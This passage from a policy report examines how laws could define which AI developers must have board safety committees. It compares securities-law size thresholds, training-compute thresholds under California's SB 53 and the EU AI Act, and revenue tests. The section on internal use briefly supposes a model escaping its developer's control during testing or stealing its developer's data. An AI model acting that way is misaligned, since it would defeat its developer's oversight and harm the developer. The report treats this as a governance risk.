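There are 30 extra companies just below the $75 million line and 30 missing above it. At four companies per $1 million, the missing companies would have filled a range of 30 ÷ 4 = $7.5 million above the line. The largest company that kept its float below the line to avoid complying would therefore have had a float of 75 + 7.5 = $82.5 million. Economists call this company the marginal company, because it was indifferent between shrinking and complying.

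The marginal company, with a float of $82.5 million, had to reduce it by $7.5 million to get under the threshold, for instance by borrowing money to buy back shares. Too much debt is costly, partly because it makes bankruptcy more likely. If this extra debt costs $100,000 a year, as estimated with a model of corporate borrowing, the rule must also cost the company about $100,000 a year. The company would have complied if the rule cost less, and some companies with larger floats would also have shrunk if it cost more.

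In the model that Ewens and colleagues use, the cost of shrinking rises roughly with the square of the reduction. A company that would have been worth $76 million can get under the threshold for almost nothing. One that would have been worth $90 million complies with the rule, because shrinking would cost it nearly four times as much as it would cost a company for which shrinking and complying are equally expensive.

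Real companies do not all sit exactly at the threshold, because share prices fluctuate and cautious managers stay well below it. Ewens and colleagues therefore compare the running total of companies at or below each level of float, with the rule and without it. Bunching creates a gap between the two curves. If *A* is the area of the gap and *f* is the normal number of companies per $1 million, the distance from the threshold to the marginal company is √(2*A*/*f*). In the example, if the 30 extra companies sit right at the threshold, *A* is ½ × 30 × 7.5 = 112.5, and √(2 × 112.5 ÷ 4) again gives $7.5 million.

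They applied the method to three thresholds:

- $25 million, below which companies could publish simpler reports until 2008
- $75 million, the section 404 line, which also brought earlier filing deadlines
- $700 million, at which a newly public company stops being an emerging growth company.

Companies bunched below all three thresholds while the rules were in force. They did not bunch at the same amounts in years without the rules, or at other amounts that had no legal significance, so it is unlikely that something else caused the pattern.

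The published version of *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates that each rule costs companies near the threshold between 1.2 and 1.8 percent of their market value. For the median public company, it puts the combined cost of the three rules at 4.3 percent, or between 2.1 and 6.3 percent depending on how the results are extended to companies of other sizes. These figures are the present value of all future costs. According to Columbia Business School, the costs explained only about 7.3 percent of the decline in IPOs, which fits other evidence that regulation was not the main reason companies stayed private.

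The estimates are net of any benefit to the company, such as cheaper capital, but leave out benefits to everyone else. They also depend on the model of borrowing costs, so an error in that model would distort the estimated cost of the rule. The method works only for duties that begin at a size threshold, so it cannot estimate the cost of the audit committee rule.

### What the exemptions cost investors

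GAO reported in 2013 that exempt companies restated, or corrected, their published accounts more often than companies that needed an auditor's attestation. Its 2025 report examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Among the exempt companies, 41 of 56 (73 percent) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, which are flaws serious enough to let a significant error through. Among the others, 26 of 44 (59 percent) did. Small companies tend to have weaker controls anyway, so these differences do not show how many errors an attestation would have prevented.

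Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimate that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some exempt companies failed to report that their controls were ineffective. Because they did not fix the problems, their operating performance was $719 million lower. The failure to disclose also delayed a $935 million fall in their market value.

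Unlike the $719 million in lost performance, the $935 million was mostly a loss shifted from investors who sold during the delay to those who bought. The shares would have fallen anyway once investors knew about the weak controls. The lost performance alone was almost twice the savings in fees, but the estimate of those savings is probably too low because it leaves out the staff time that exempt companies saved.

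The revenue test of 2020 seems to have done less harm. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) compared newly exempt companies with companies just above the revenue line and found no evidence that the exemption led to more material weaknesses or more errors in the accounts. Few of the exempt companies voluntarily paid for an attestation, which suggests that most did not think it worth the money. These results may differ from the earlier ones because a company with little revenue has less revenue to misstate.

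Researchers have not settled whether section 404, or the act as a whole, was worth its cost. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed a decade of studies and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but found only weak evidence that the act was the cause.

### The SEC's 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many more companies by requiring the attestation only from large accelerated filers and raising the float threshold for that category from $700 million to $2 billion. A company would have to meet the threshold two years in a row, with its float calculated from its average share price over ten trading days instead of the price on one day. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) estimates that the category would shrink from 35.4 to 19.2 percent of reporting companies. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by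 late October.

The agency argues that lower costs would encourage companies to go public and stay public, and that the remaining large accelerated filers would account for 93.5 percent of total float. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal. By his count, about 1,600 companies would no longer need an attestation, 58 percent of those that now do. He objects that the share of total float is the wrong measure because the present rules protect investors company by company, and good controls at other companies don't help someone who loses money on a badly run one.

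Georgiev's strongest examples concern another part of the proposal, under which no company could become a large accelerated filer until it had reported to the SEC for five years. GE Vernova, a maker of power equipment that separated from General Electric in 2024, had a float of $144 billion and already meets the attestation requirement, but it would become exempt. SpaceX and Anthropic, two of the most valuable companies in the world, will both need an attestation for 2027 under the present rules. Under the proposal, neither would need one before 2031. The exemption was originally meant for companies worth less than $75 million.

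The SEC can propose this without new legislation because the Dodd-Frank exemption covers any company that is not an accelerated filer "as defined by the Commission". Georgiev questions whether that wording gives the agency power to make so large a change. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories* points out that the SEC cannot abolish the emerging growth company category by rule, because Congress defined it in the statute. The ELEVATE Act, which the House Financial Services Committee approved by 50 votes to 1 in May 2025, would let emerging growth companies that separate from a parent publish two years of accounts instead of three, but it would not change the attestation requirement.

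### Lessons for a safety statute

Bunching is worst when several expensive duties begin at the same threshold. A company about to cross $75 million in 2004 faced all of section 404 and earlier filing deadlines at once. Spreading the duties across several thresholds reduces the incentive to hold back at each one, although companies then face more of them. Suppose the hypothetical rule above consisted of four duties that cost $25,000 a year each and began at four widely spaced floats. Since the cost of shrinking rises with the square of the reduction, companies would hold back over a range of about $3.75 million at each threshold instead of $7.5 million at one. Sixty companies would hold back instead of 30, but the combined cost of holding back would fall by half, from about $1 million a year to $500,000.

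Sarbanes-Oxley requires every listed company to have an audit committee, which is cheap, but requires only larger companies to obtain the attestation, which is expensive. A safety statute could likewise require a board committee at every covered developer and reserve the most expensive outside audits for the largest. This would work less well if the committee could stop a release, because the committee might then cost a developer more than the audits.

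The choice of measure matters as much as the number of thresholds. Managers can lower their company's public float by buying back shares or announcing bad news at the right moment, and the SEC made this easier by measuring float on a single day. Ewens and colleagues consider revenue much harder to manipulate, since a company that turns away customers loses money directly. Averaging over longer periods and setting different thresholds for entry and exit also make any measure harder to manipulate.

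A fixed dollar threshold covers more companies as prices rise. When the SEC set the $700 million line for its strictest duties in 2005, about 18 percent of companies were above it. By 2024 the figure was 35.4 percent, although nobody had decided to extend those duties to a larger share of companies. The $75 million line dates from 2002 and would be roughly $135 million in 2026 prices. By contrast, Congress required the SEC to adjust the revenue limit for emerging growth companies every five years, and the limit has risen from $1 billion to $1.235 billion. A measure of AI development may need adjustment much more often, and for reasons other than inflation.

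### Small companies with capable models

Exempting small companies makes sense for investor protection because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If a company's float is $50 million, its public shareholders can lose at most $50 million in a fraud. Losses across the whole market are also limited because small companies account for little of the total float. According to the SEC, non-accelerated filers made up 51.9 percent of reporting companies in 2024 but had only 1.2 percent of the float, so exempting them left almost all of it under the full rules.

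The potential harm from an AI model does not depend on the developer's revenue or number of employees. Small teams have built very capable models. In January 2025, DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, which came close to the best American models of the time. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at around $30 billion that year, when it reportedly had about 20 employees and no product.

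Safe Superintelligence would closely fit the SEC's revenue test because, like many biotechnology firms, it plans to spend years on research before it sells anything. But a biotechnology firm exempt from the auditor's attestation still has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a drug. An AI developer exempt from a safety statute because of its low revenue might have no other regulator checking its models. The same problem arises under any law that, like SB 53, reserves its main duties for developers with large revenues.

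The argument about cost also doesn't apply to every company with a small staff. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars can pay a few directors. It might still struggle to find independent directors who understand its research, and a committee could slow a 20-person team more than it would slow Google. Those are reasons to give the laboratory more time to form a committee, as the exchanges do after an IPO, rather than exempt it.

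## Defining covered developers by computing power

A small laboratory can develop a dangerous model without revenue or public shareholders, but none has yet been able to train a frontier model without vast computation. California and the European Union therefore begin their definitions with training compute.

### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. Developers measure training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most current language models, a short formula gives the approximate training compute:

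C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the error.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold of 10²⁶.

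N should include only active parameters, the ones that a model uses for a given token. *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists DBRX, a 2024 model from Databricks, with 132 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active, and 12 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations with the active parameters and 9.5 × 10²⁴ with all of them, so a statute that didn't specify which parameters to count would invite disputes.

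A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed they achieved. If 50,000 chips each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and average 40 percent of it, together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

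The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods and allow an error of 30 percent. SB 53's definitions specify no method or margin of error. With a 30 percent error, the true figure for the model in the example could be as low as 8.4 × 10²⁵, so an honest developer this close to the threshold might not know whether the law covers it.

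### California's definitions

SB 53, in the text from Counsel Stack, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model whose training used "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". Integers and floating-point numbers are two formats in which chips store numbers, and the law counts both so that a developer can't avoid the definition by switching formats. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, produce general outputs and be adaptable to many tasks, so a weather model would not qualify however much computation its training used.

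A "frontier developer" is a person, which in law includes a company, who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition includes computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", so a company that plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations is covered from the first day of training. A regulator could prove the plan from budgets and chip contracts. If the company abandons the plan after 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it is less clear whether it is still covered, because it initiated the training of a frontier model but never finished one and no longer intends to.

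The total also includes computing power used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, releases it, and later uses another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total is then 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the developer has crossed the threshold without starting a new model.

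An earlier version of SB 53 also covered some models below the threshold and let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors dropped both provisions to address opponents' concerns. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that under the final law, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

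### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. The act presumes that a general-purpose model above this level has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's provider, usually the company that developed it, must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to impose fines for violations since 2 August 2026.

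A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. It can't use its safeguards as grounds for rebuttal, because the Commission treats those as managing the risk rather than as evidence that no risk exists. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable or has an equivalent impact. California doesn't let developers above its threshold rebut their coverage, or let officials designate developers below it.

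The Commission expects developers to estimate their training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The guidelines treat everything the original provider does to the model afterward as part of the same model's lifecycle, much as SB 53 does.

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a model above the threshold, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large, but expected more in the future. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

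### Which models exceed the thresholds

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group, identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in a list that ends in mid-2025. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Above California's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | No |
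| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Probably |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Some of these estimates are rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. When the group tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that large, GPT-4.5 could fall on either side of California's threshold. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4, from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, also includes the threshold.

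As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Larger runs have probably taken place in secret, since Epoch also finds that the compute used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year.

Forecasters expect many more models to cross both thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), from a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted about 30 released models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶ as of April 2025. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ (90 percent range 45 to 148). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicts about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate trends in spending and hardware, which could slow if investors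 lose confidence or electricity runs short.

For a board mandate, the number of companies matters more than the number of models, because a company with ten frontier models needs only one committee. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 companies, and the two that used more than 10²⁶ operations came from Anthropic and xAI. One of the 12 was Aramco, the Saudi oil company, whose model used an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A mandate at the EU's threshold could therefore have required Aramco's board to have an AI safety committee.

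### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the best available measure for identifying general-purpose models that need further scrutiny. Compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, and a developer can calculate it before the model exists, when its abilities can't yet be tested. Calculating it early is particularly useful for a board mandate because directors need to be in place before managers decide whether to release a model.

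Outsiders can also verify compute. A cloud company has records of how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so an inspector could compare them with the developer's estimate. Epoch AI had difficulty estimating compute from test scores, which shows that a statute would need to give inspectors access to the cloud company's records.

Compute is also linked to cost. An analysis for the California Legislature describes the companies above 10²⁶ operations as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so they can afford a few independent directors. The number of operations doesn't depend on whether a developer is listed, private or controlled by a nonprofit, so a company can't lower it by delaying an IPO or moving its shares into investment vehicles.

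Heim and Koessler defend using compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise recommends it as an initial measure. Selecting a harmless model by mistake does little harm if the next step is a test, because the model can pass. A requirement to have a safety committee lasts longer, and a company covered by mistake would have to recruit directors and reorganize its board. The EU's option to rebut the presumption would therefore be useful in a board mandate too.

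### The case against a compute threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computation. DeepSeek built its highly capable R1 on V3. The company reports that V3 has 37 billion active parameters and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Reinforcement learning added to the total for R1, but DeepSeek is not among the developers on Epoch AI's list.

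Larger training runs have also brought less reliable gains. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of early 2025, was widely seen as disappointing. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the last, but GPT-5 did not. Its initial training would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern. These examples weaken the link between compute and capability but don't remove it, because a developer with efficient methods can usually get an even better model with more compute.

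Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", makes training compute harder to attribute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total, but must count the compute used to generate non-public training data, including discarded examples. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, uses it to train a student with 5 × 10²⁵, and releases only the student. The student is below California's threshold, but SB 53 would still cover the company because it trained the teacher. A law that covers companies handles distillation within one company better than a law that applies only to released models. It would still not cover a second company that paid for access to the teacher and trained its own student on the outputs.

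Training compute also omits the computation a model performs when people use it. Many recent models answer hard questions better when they generate long chains of reasoning first, so a small model with more time to reason may match a larger one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Developers can therefore give their models much more time to work without changing the training total.

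The Commission also excludes from the total any experiment whose only contribution to a model is what researchers learned from it. This exclusion is sensible for judging one model, but it makes the total a poor guide to how much dangerous research a company could carry out. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

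*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the European regulatory think tank CERRE, objects that the EU's compute thresholds measure only one dimension and depart from the principle that laws should not favor particular technologies. A company could stay under such a threshold by changing its training method and still build an equally capable model. *The Limits of Thresholds*, from the AI developer Cohere, adds that risk depends on factors beyond a model's capability. Compute doesn't indicate, for instance, whether a developer has restricted access to its model.

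#### Should the threshold rise or fall?

As chips improve and data centers grow, training runs that once required the world's largest cluster become routine. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one Microsoft site to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, that capacity would allow about 47 runs a month at California's threshold.

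This growth is a reason to raise the threshold, because otherwise it will cover models far behind the best. But training a model with a given dangerous ability takes less computation every year, which is a reason to lower it. The choice should depend on the law's purpose. The EU act compares models with the most advanced ones, so its threshold should rise as they improve. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths and property damage, which do not become less serious when other companies build better models. The case for keeping the threshold fixed or lowering it is stronger for a statute concerned with that kind of harm, even though more companies would then need committees.

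France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise its threshold, partly to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can revise the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi 2026) reported in April 2026 that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months.

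A threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it, as companies did with public float under Sarbanes-Oxley. The developer in the first example could train on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, which would lower its total from 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to 9.6 × 10²⁵. Its model would probably lose little capability, and the developer might accept that loss to avoid a committee that could block its releases. A developer planning 5 × 10²⁶ operations would have to cut its training compute by four-fifths, so the developers furthest above the threshold would find it hardest to avoid.

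### Hard cases

#### Fine-tuning another company's model

Many developers publish their models' weights, the parameter values that let anyone run or modify the model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes its weights, and another company trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵. Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, more than California's threshold, but neither company did that much computation itself.

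Under SB 53, the original training run counts toward whether a model is a frontier model. But a frontier developer must be someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, which suggests that only the company's own computation counts. On this reading, the law covers neither company. On the opposite reading, a student who briefly fine-tuned a very large open model could become a frontier developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company becomes a provider because it used more than a third of the original total, which is about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

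SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also covered derivatives of large models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. For a board mandate, something like the EU's one-third rule would work better than covering every derivative, because it would exempt a student who made minor changes to a model but cover a company that made substantial ones. The rule should also set an absolute minimum amount of computation. Otherwise, a company that used a small amount to change a small model could need a committee.

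#### Joint training

If two companies each contribute 6 × 10²⁵ operations to one model, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. SB 53 doesn't specify whether each company is responsible for the whole. If they set up a joint company to do the training, that company is clearly a frontier developer, but its board may only carry out its owners' instructions. The Commission usually treats the coordinator of a consortium as the provider and decides unusual cases individually. A board mandate could instead attribute the full total to every participant with a say in the model's release, which would leave out a university that contributed only data.

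#### Buying finished weights

SB 53 does not make a company that buys a finished model a frontier developer, because the buyer did not train it. The seller keeps that status even if it deletes its own copy. In the EU, a developer that supplies its model to a buyer on the European market is normally the provider. Neither rule is a good way to decide which company must have a safety committee, because the committee needs to be at the company that decides what happens to the model next. A statute could instead cover anyone who acquires exclusive control of a frontier model's weights. If it covered everyone who obtained a copy, it would include thousands of businesses that had only downloaded an open model.

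#### Training abroad

SB 53's definitions do not depend on where the data center is. The EU act applies to foreign developers that supply models to the European market, regardless of where they train them. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes distribution and use in Europe, but a customer builds the model into a product sold there, the act treats the customer as the provider. A trigger based on the location of the chips would be easy to avoid, since a developer can rent computing power abroad without moving its staff or headquarters. Whether a legislature can dictate the structure of a foreign company's board is a separate question.

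#### Using a model only internally

SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it begins training, even if it never offers the model to anyone else. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it could cover harm from a model that escaped its developer's control during testing. The EU act generally applies when a company places a model on the market. The Commission treats internal use as placing on the market only if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that used a model solely to speed up its own research might therefore have no duties under the act. A safety committee should follow California's approach, because a model can help build its successor, or steal data from its developer, before any customer has used it.

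### Applying a model threshold to a board

A developer can train a model in two months and retire it a year later, but its board continues. A statute that based a board mandate on training compute would therefore have to specify when the duty begins, which company has it and when it ends. SB 53 can be less precise about these points because a company can publish or withdraw a safety framework much faster than it can reorganize its board.

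#### When the duty begins

If the duty began when a model crossed the threshold, developers would often form the committee too late to influence that model's training. In the earlier example, a cluster of 50,000 chips reached 10²⁶ operations in 58 days, which is little time to find independent directors who understand AI. But if developers had a year to comply, as companies do after an IPO, they could release several models before the committee was fully independent.

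Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the EU when they commit resources to the initial training run. A board mandate could begin at the same point, since developers usually arrange chips and electricity well before training starts. The statute could require one independent member before training begins and a fully independent committee before the model's release or first substantial internal use. For models that cross the threshold through later training, the developer would have to keep a running total of the computing power used, as the Commission already expects.

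#### Which company in a group

SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't count their computation. A group could have one subsidiary do the initial training with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and another do reinforcement learning with 5 × 10²⁵. The model would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but each subsidiary could argue that it had used too little computing power to be a frontier developer. A board mandate should count the computation of all affiliates together and place the duty on the company that controls them.

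The developer often doesn't own the chips it uses. For example, Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. The duty should fall on the company that directs the training, though the law could also require the owner to keep records of who used its chips.

#### When the duty ends

SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that trained one in 2025 would apparently remain a frontier developer forever. Inflection AI shows why this would be a problem in a board mandate. It trained Inflection-2 in 2023 using about 10²⁵ operations, roughly the EU's threshold. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. If a mandate were permanent and its threshold were just below 10²⁵ operations, Inflection would still need a safety committee, even though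 the people who built the model had left.

The duty could end once a company had trained no covered model for, say, two years and no longer ran or stored one. Like the SEC's lower exit thresholds, the waiting period would prevent frequent changes of status, so a developer could not dissolve its committee between training runs. Open models need a separate rule because a developer cannot withdraw weights it has published. A committee could still oversee warnings and updates for a time, but keeping it permanently would do little about copies the company doesn't control.

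The statute must also specify what happens if the threshold rises. If it rose from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, a company whose largest model used 5 × 10²⁶ would no longer be covered, although the model would be no less dangerous. Lawmakers could apply the new threshold only to future models and require companies to keep their existing committees until they retire their older models.

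## Defining covered developers by revenue or AI spending

A board mandate based on revenue or spending does not lapse when a company retires a model, because the company keeps earning and spending. California, New York and the sponsors of the main federal bill already use these measures to decide which developers with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations owe the heavier duties. Some older laws set requirements for board composition based on company size alone, even for companies that have never sold shares to the public.

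### Board duties that depend on size

Germany uses the number of employees to decide which companies must give employees seats on their boards. A large German company normally has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Once a company has more than 500 employees in Germany, they elect a third of the supervisory board. Above 2,000, they elect half, but the chair has a second vote in a tie, and the shareholders' side can choose the chair if the board can't agree. The rules cover the GmbH, the usual form for a private company. A GmbH with 500 employees or fewer doesn't need a supervisory board, but growing past 500 can oblige it to create one. Employees hold half the supervisory board seats at Robert Bosch GmbH, an unlisted car-parts maker.

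Investors might put less money into a company whose board they do not fully control. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). In August 1994 Germany stopped requiring employee directors at new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but kept the requirement for existing ones. Companies founded before the change invested no less than those founded after it, and possibly more. The result applies only loosely to AI developers, because investors might lose more from a safety committee that could stop a release than from a minority of employee directors.

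California applies a revenue test to charities. Its Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004, passed two years after Sarbanes-Oxley, requires a charitable corporation with gross revenue of $2 million or more to hire an independent auditor and appoint an audit committee. Government grants don't count toward the total if the agency that made them already requires an accounting. Staff, the president and the treasurer may not sit on the committee. The committee has less power than a listed company's because it recommends an auditor to the board rather than appointing one itself.

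Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a much broader mandate in the Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018, which Congress never passed. The bill would have required any American company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, listed or private, to obtain a federal charter and let its employees elect at least 40 percent of its directors.

### How German companies stay outside

In 2020 the Hans Böckler Foundation, a research institute linked to the trade unions, counted about 300 companies that had more than 2,000 employees in Germany but did not give them half the board seats. More than 100 of these companies ignored the law, and the others had found legal ways around it.

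The German statutes cover only the legal forms they list, all of them German. A business can therefore avoid them by organizing as a partnership whose managing partner is a Dutch or British company. It can also become a *Societas Europaea* (SE), a company form under EU law. Managers and employees negotiate over board seats when the SE is founded, and the fallback rules preserve whatever representation the employees had before. A company that converts with 450 employees can usually grow to 10,000 without giving them any seats. Tesla's factory near Berlin belongs to an SE with no employee representatives on its board. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a holding SE founded without employees does not have to open negotiations later merely because it has acquired subsidiaries with employees.

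Corporate groups can also divide their staff among subsidiaries. For the 500-employee threshold, a parent counts its subsidiaries' employees only if it has a formal control agreement with them or has fully integrated them. If a parent with 20 employees owns three subsidiaries with 450 each, the group employs 1,370 people, but without such an agreement or integration, none of its companies has to give employees a board seat. Under the 2,000-employee law, employees across the whole group generally count.

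An AI statute can avoid these gaps by covering every kind of legal entity, adding affiliates together and repeating the test as a company grows. But it should not copy the headcount test, which would miss small laboratories with large budgets. Safe Superintelligence, for example, reportedly had about 20 employees in 2025.

### California's $500 million test

SB 53 applies its main duties only to a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer whose gross revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts a company as an affiliate whether control is direct or through intermediaries. A frontier developer with less revenue must still report critical safety incidents within 15 days and publish a short report on each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended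 uses.

Until the summer of 2025, SB 53 had only a compute threshold. According to the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), the committee added a $100 million revenue test to spare smaller startups and took the figure from a proposal Anthropic had published earlier that month. Anthropic had suggested two alternative thresholds, annual revenue of around $100 million or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. California adopted only the revenue figure, so a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell fell outside the main duties.

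By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Its analysis contains no calculation linking $500 million to risk or to the cost of complying. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further amendments.

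The test responds slowly to growth because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. If a developer launched its first product in January 2026 and earned $3 billion by December, it would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2027, and it could release several models before then. The legislature may soon reconsider the definition, since California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by that date. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* also requires the department to consider national and international standards.

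### New York's move from compute cost to revenue

The RAISE Act originally used a different measure of size. As introduced, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453* defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, at least one of which had cost more than $5 million. The bill exempted accredited universities for academic research. A company that bought all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model took over the seller's duties.

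The developer calculated the cost at average American cloud prices on the day training began, regardless of what it actually paid. This treated a company that rents its chips the same as Google, which designs its own. But a fixed dollar amount buys more computation as prices fall. The run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour and $70 million at $1. The same model could therefore put its developer above the threshold in one year and leave it below in another.

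New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before and after signing it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendment replaced the compute-cost test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the new threshold as identical to the one in SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) has the same $500 million figure and the same broad definition of affiliates.

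Using the same definitions in both states makes compliance easier, but it also excludes some companies that the earlier bill covered. A laboratory that spent $140 million on a single training run without ever having a customer was a large developer under that bill but would not be one under the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act's two measures

The federal FRONTIER Act combines revenue with spending. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations belongs to the "large" tier if, together with its affiliates, it meets both of these conditions over the preceding 36 months:

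- gross revenues above $50 million
- at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures.

A developer is in the "very large" tier if it has revenues above $5 billion and expenditures of at least $10 billion over the same period. Developers in this tier must have an outside organization verify their safety measures. A developer in a higher tier also has all the duties of the lower ones.

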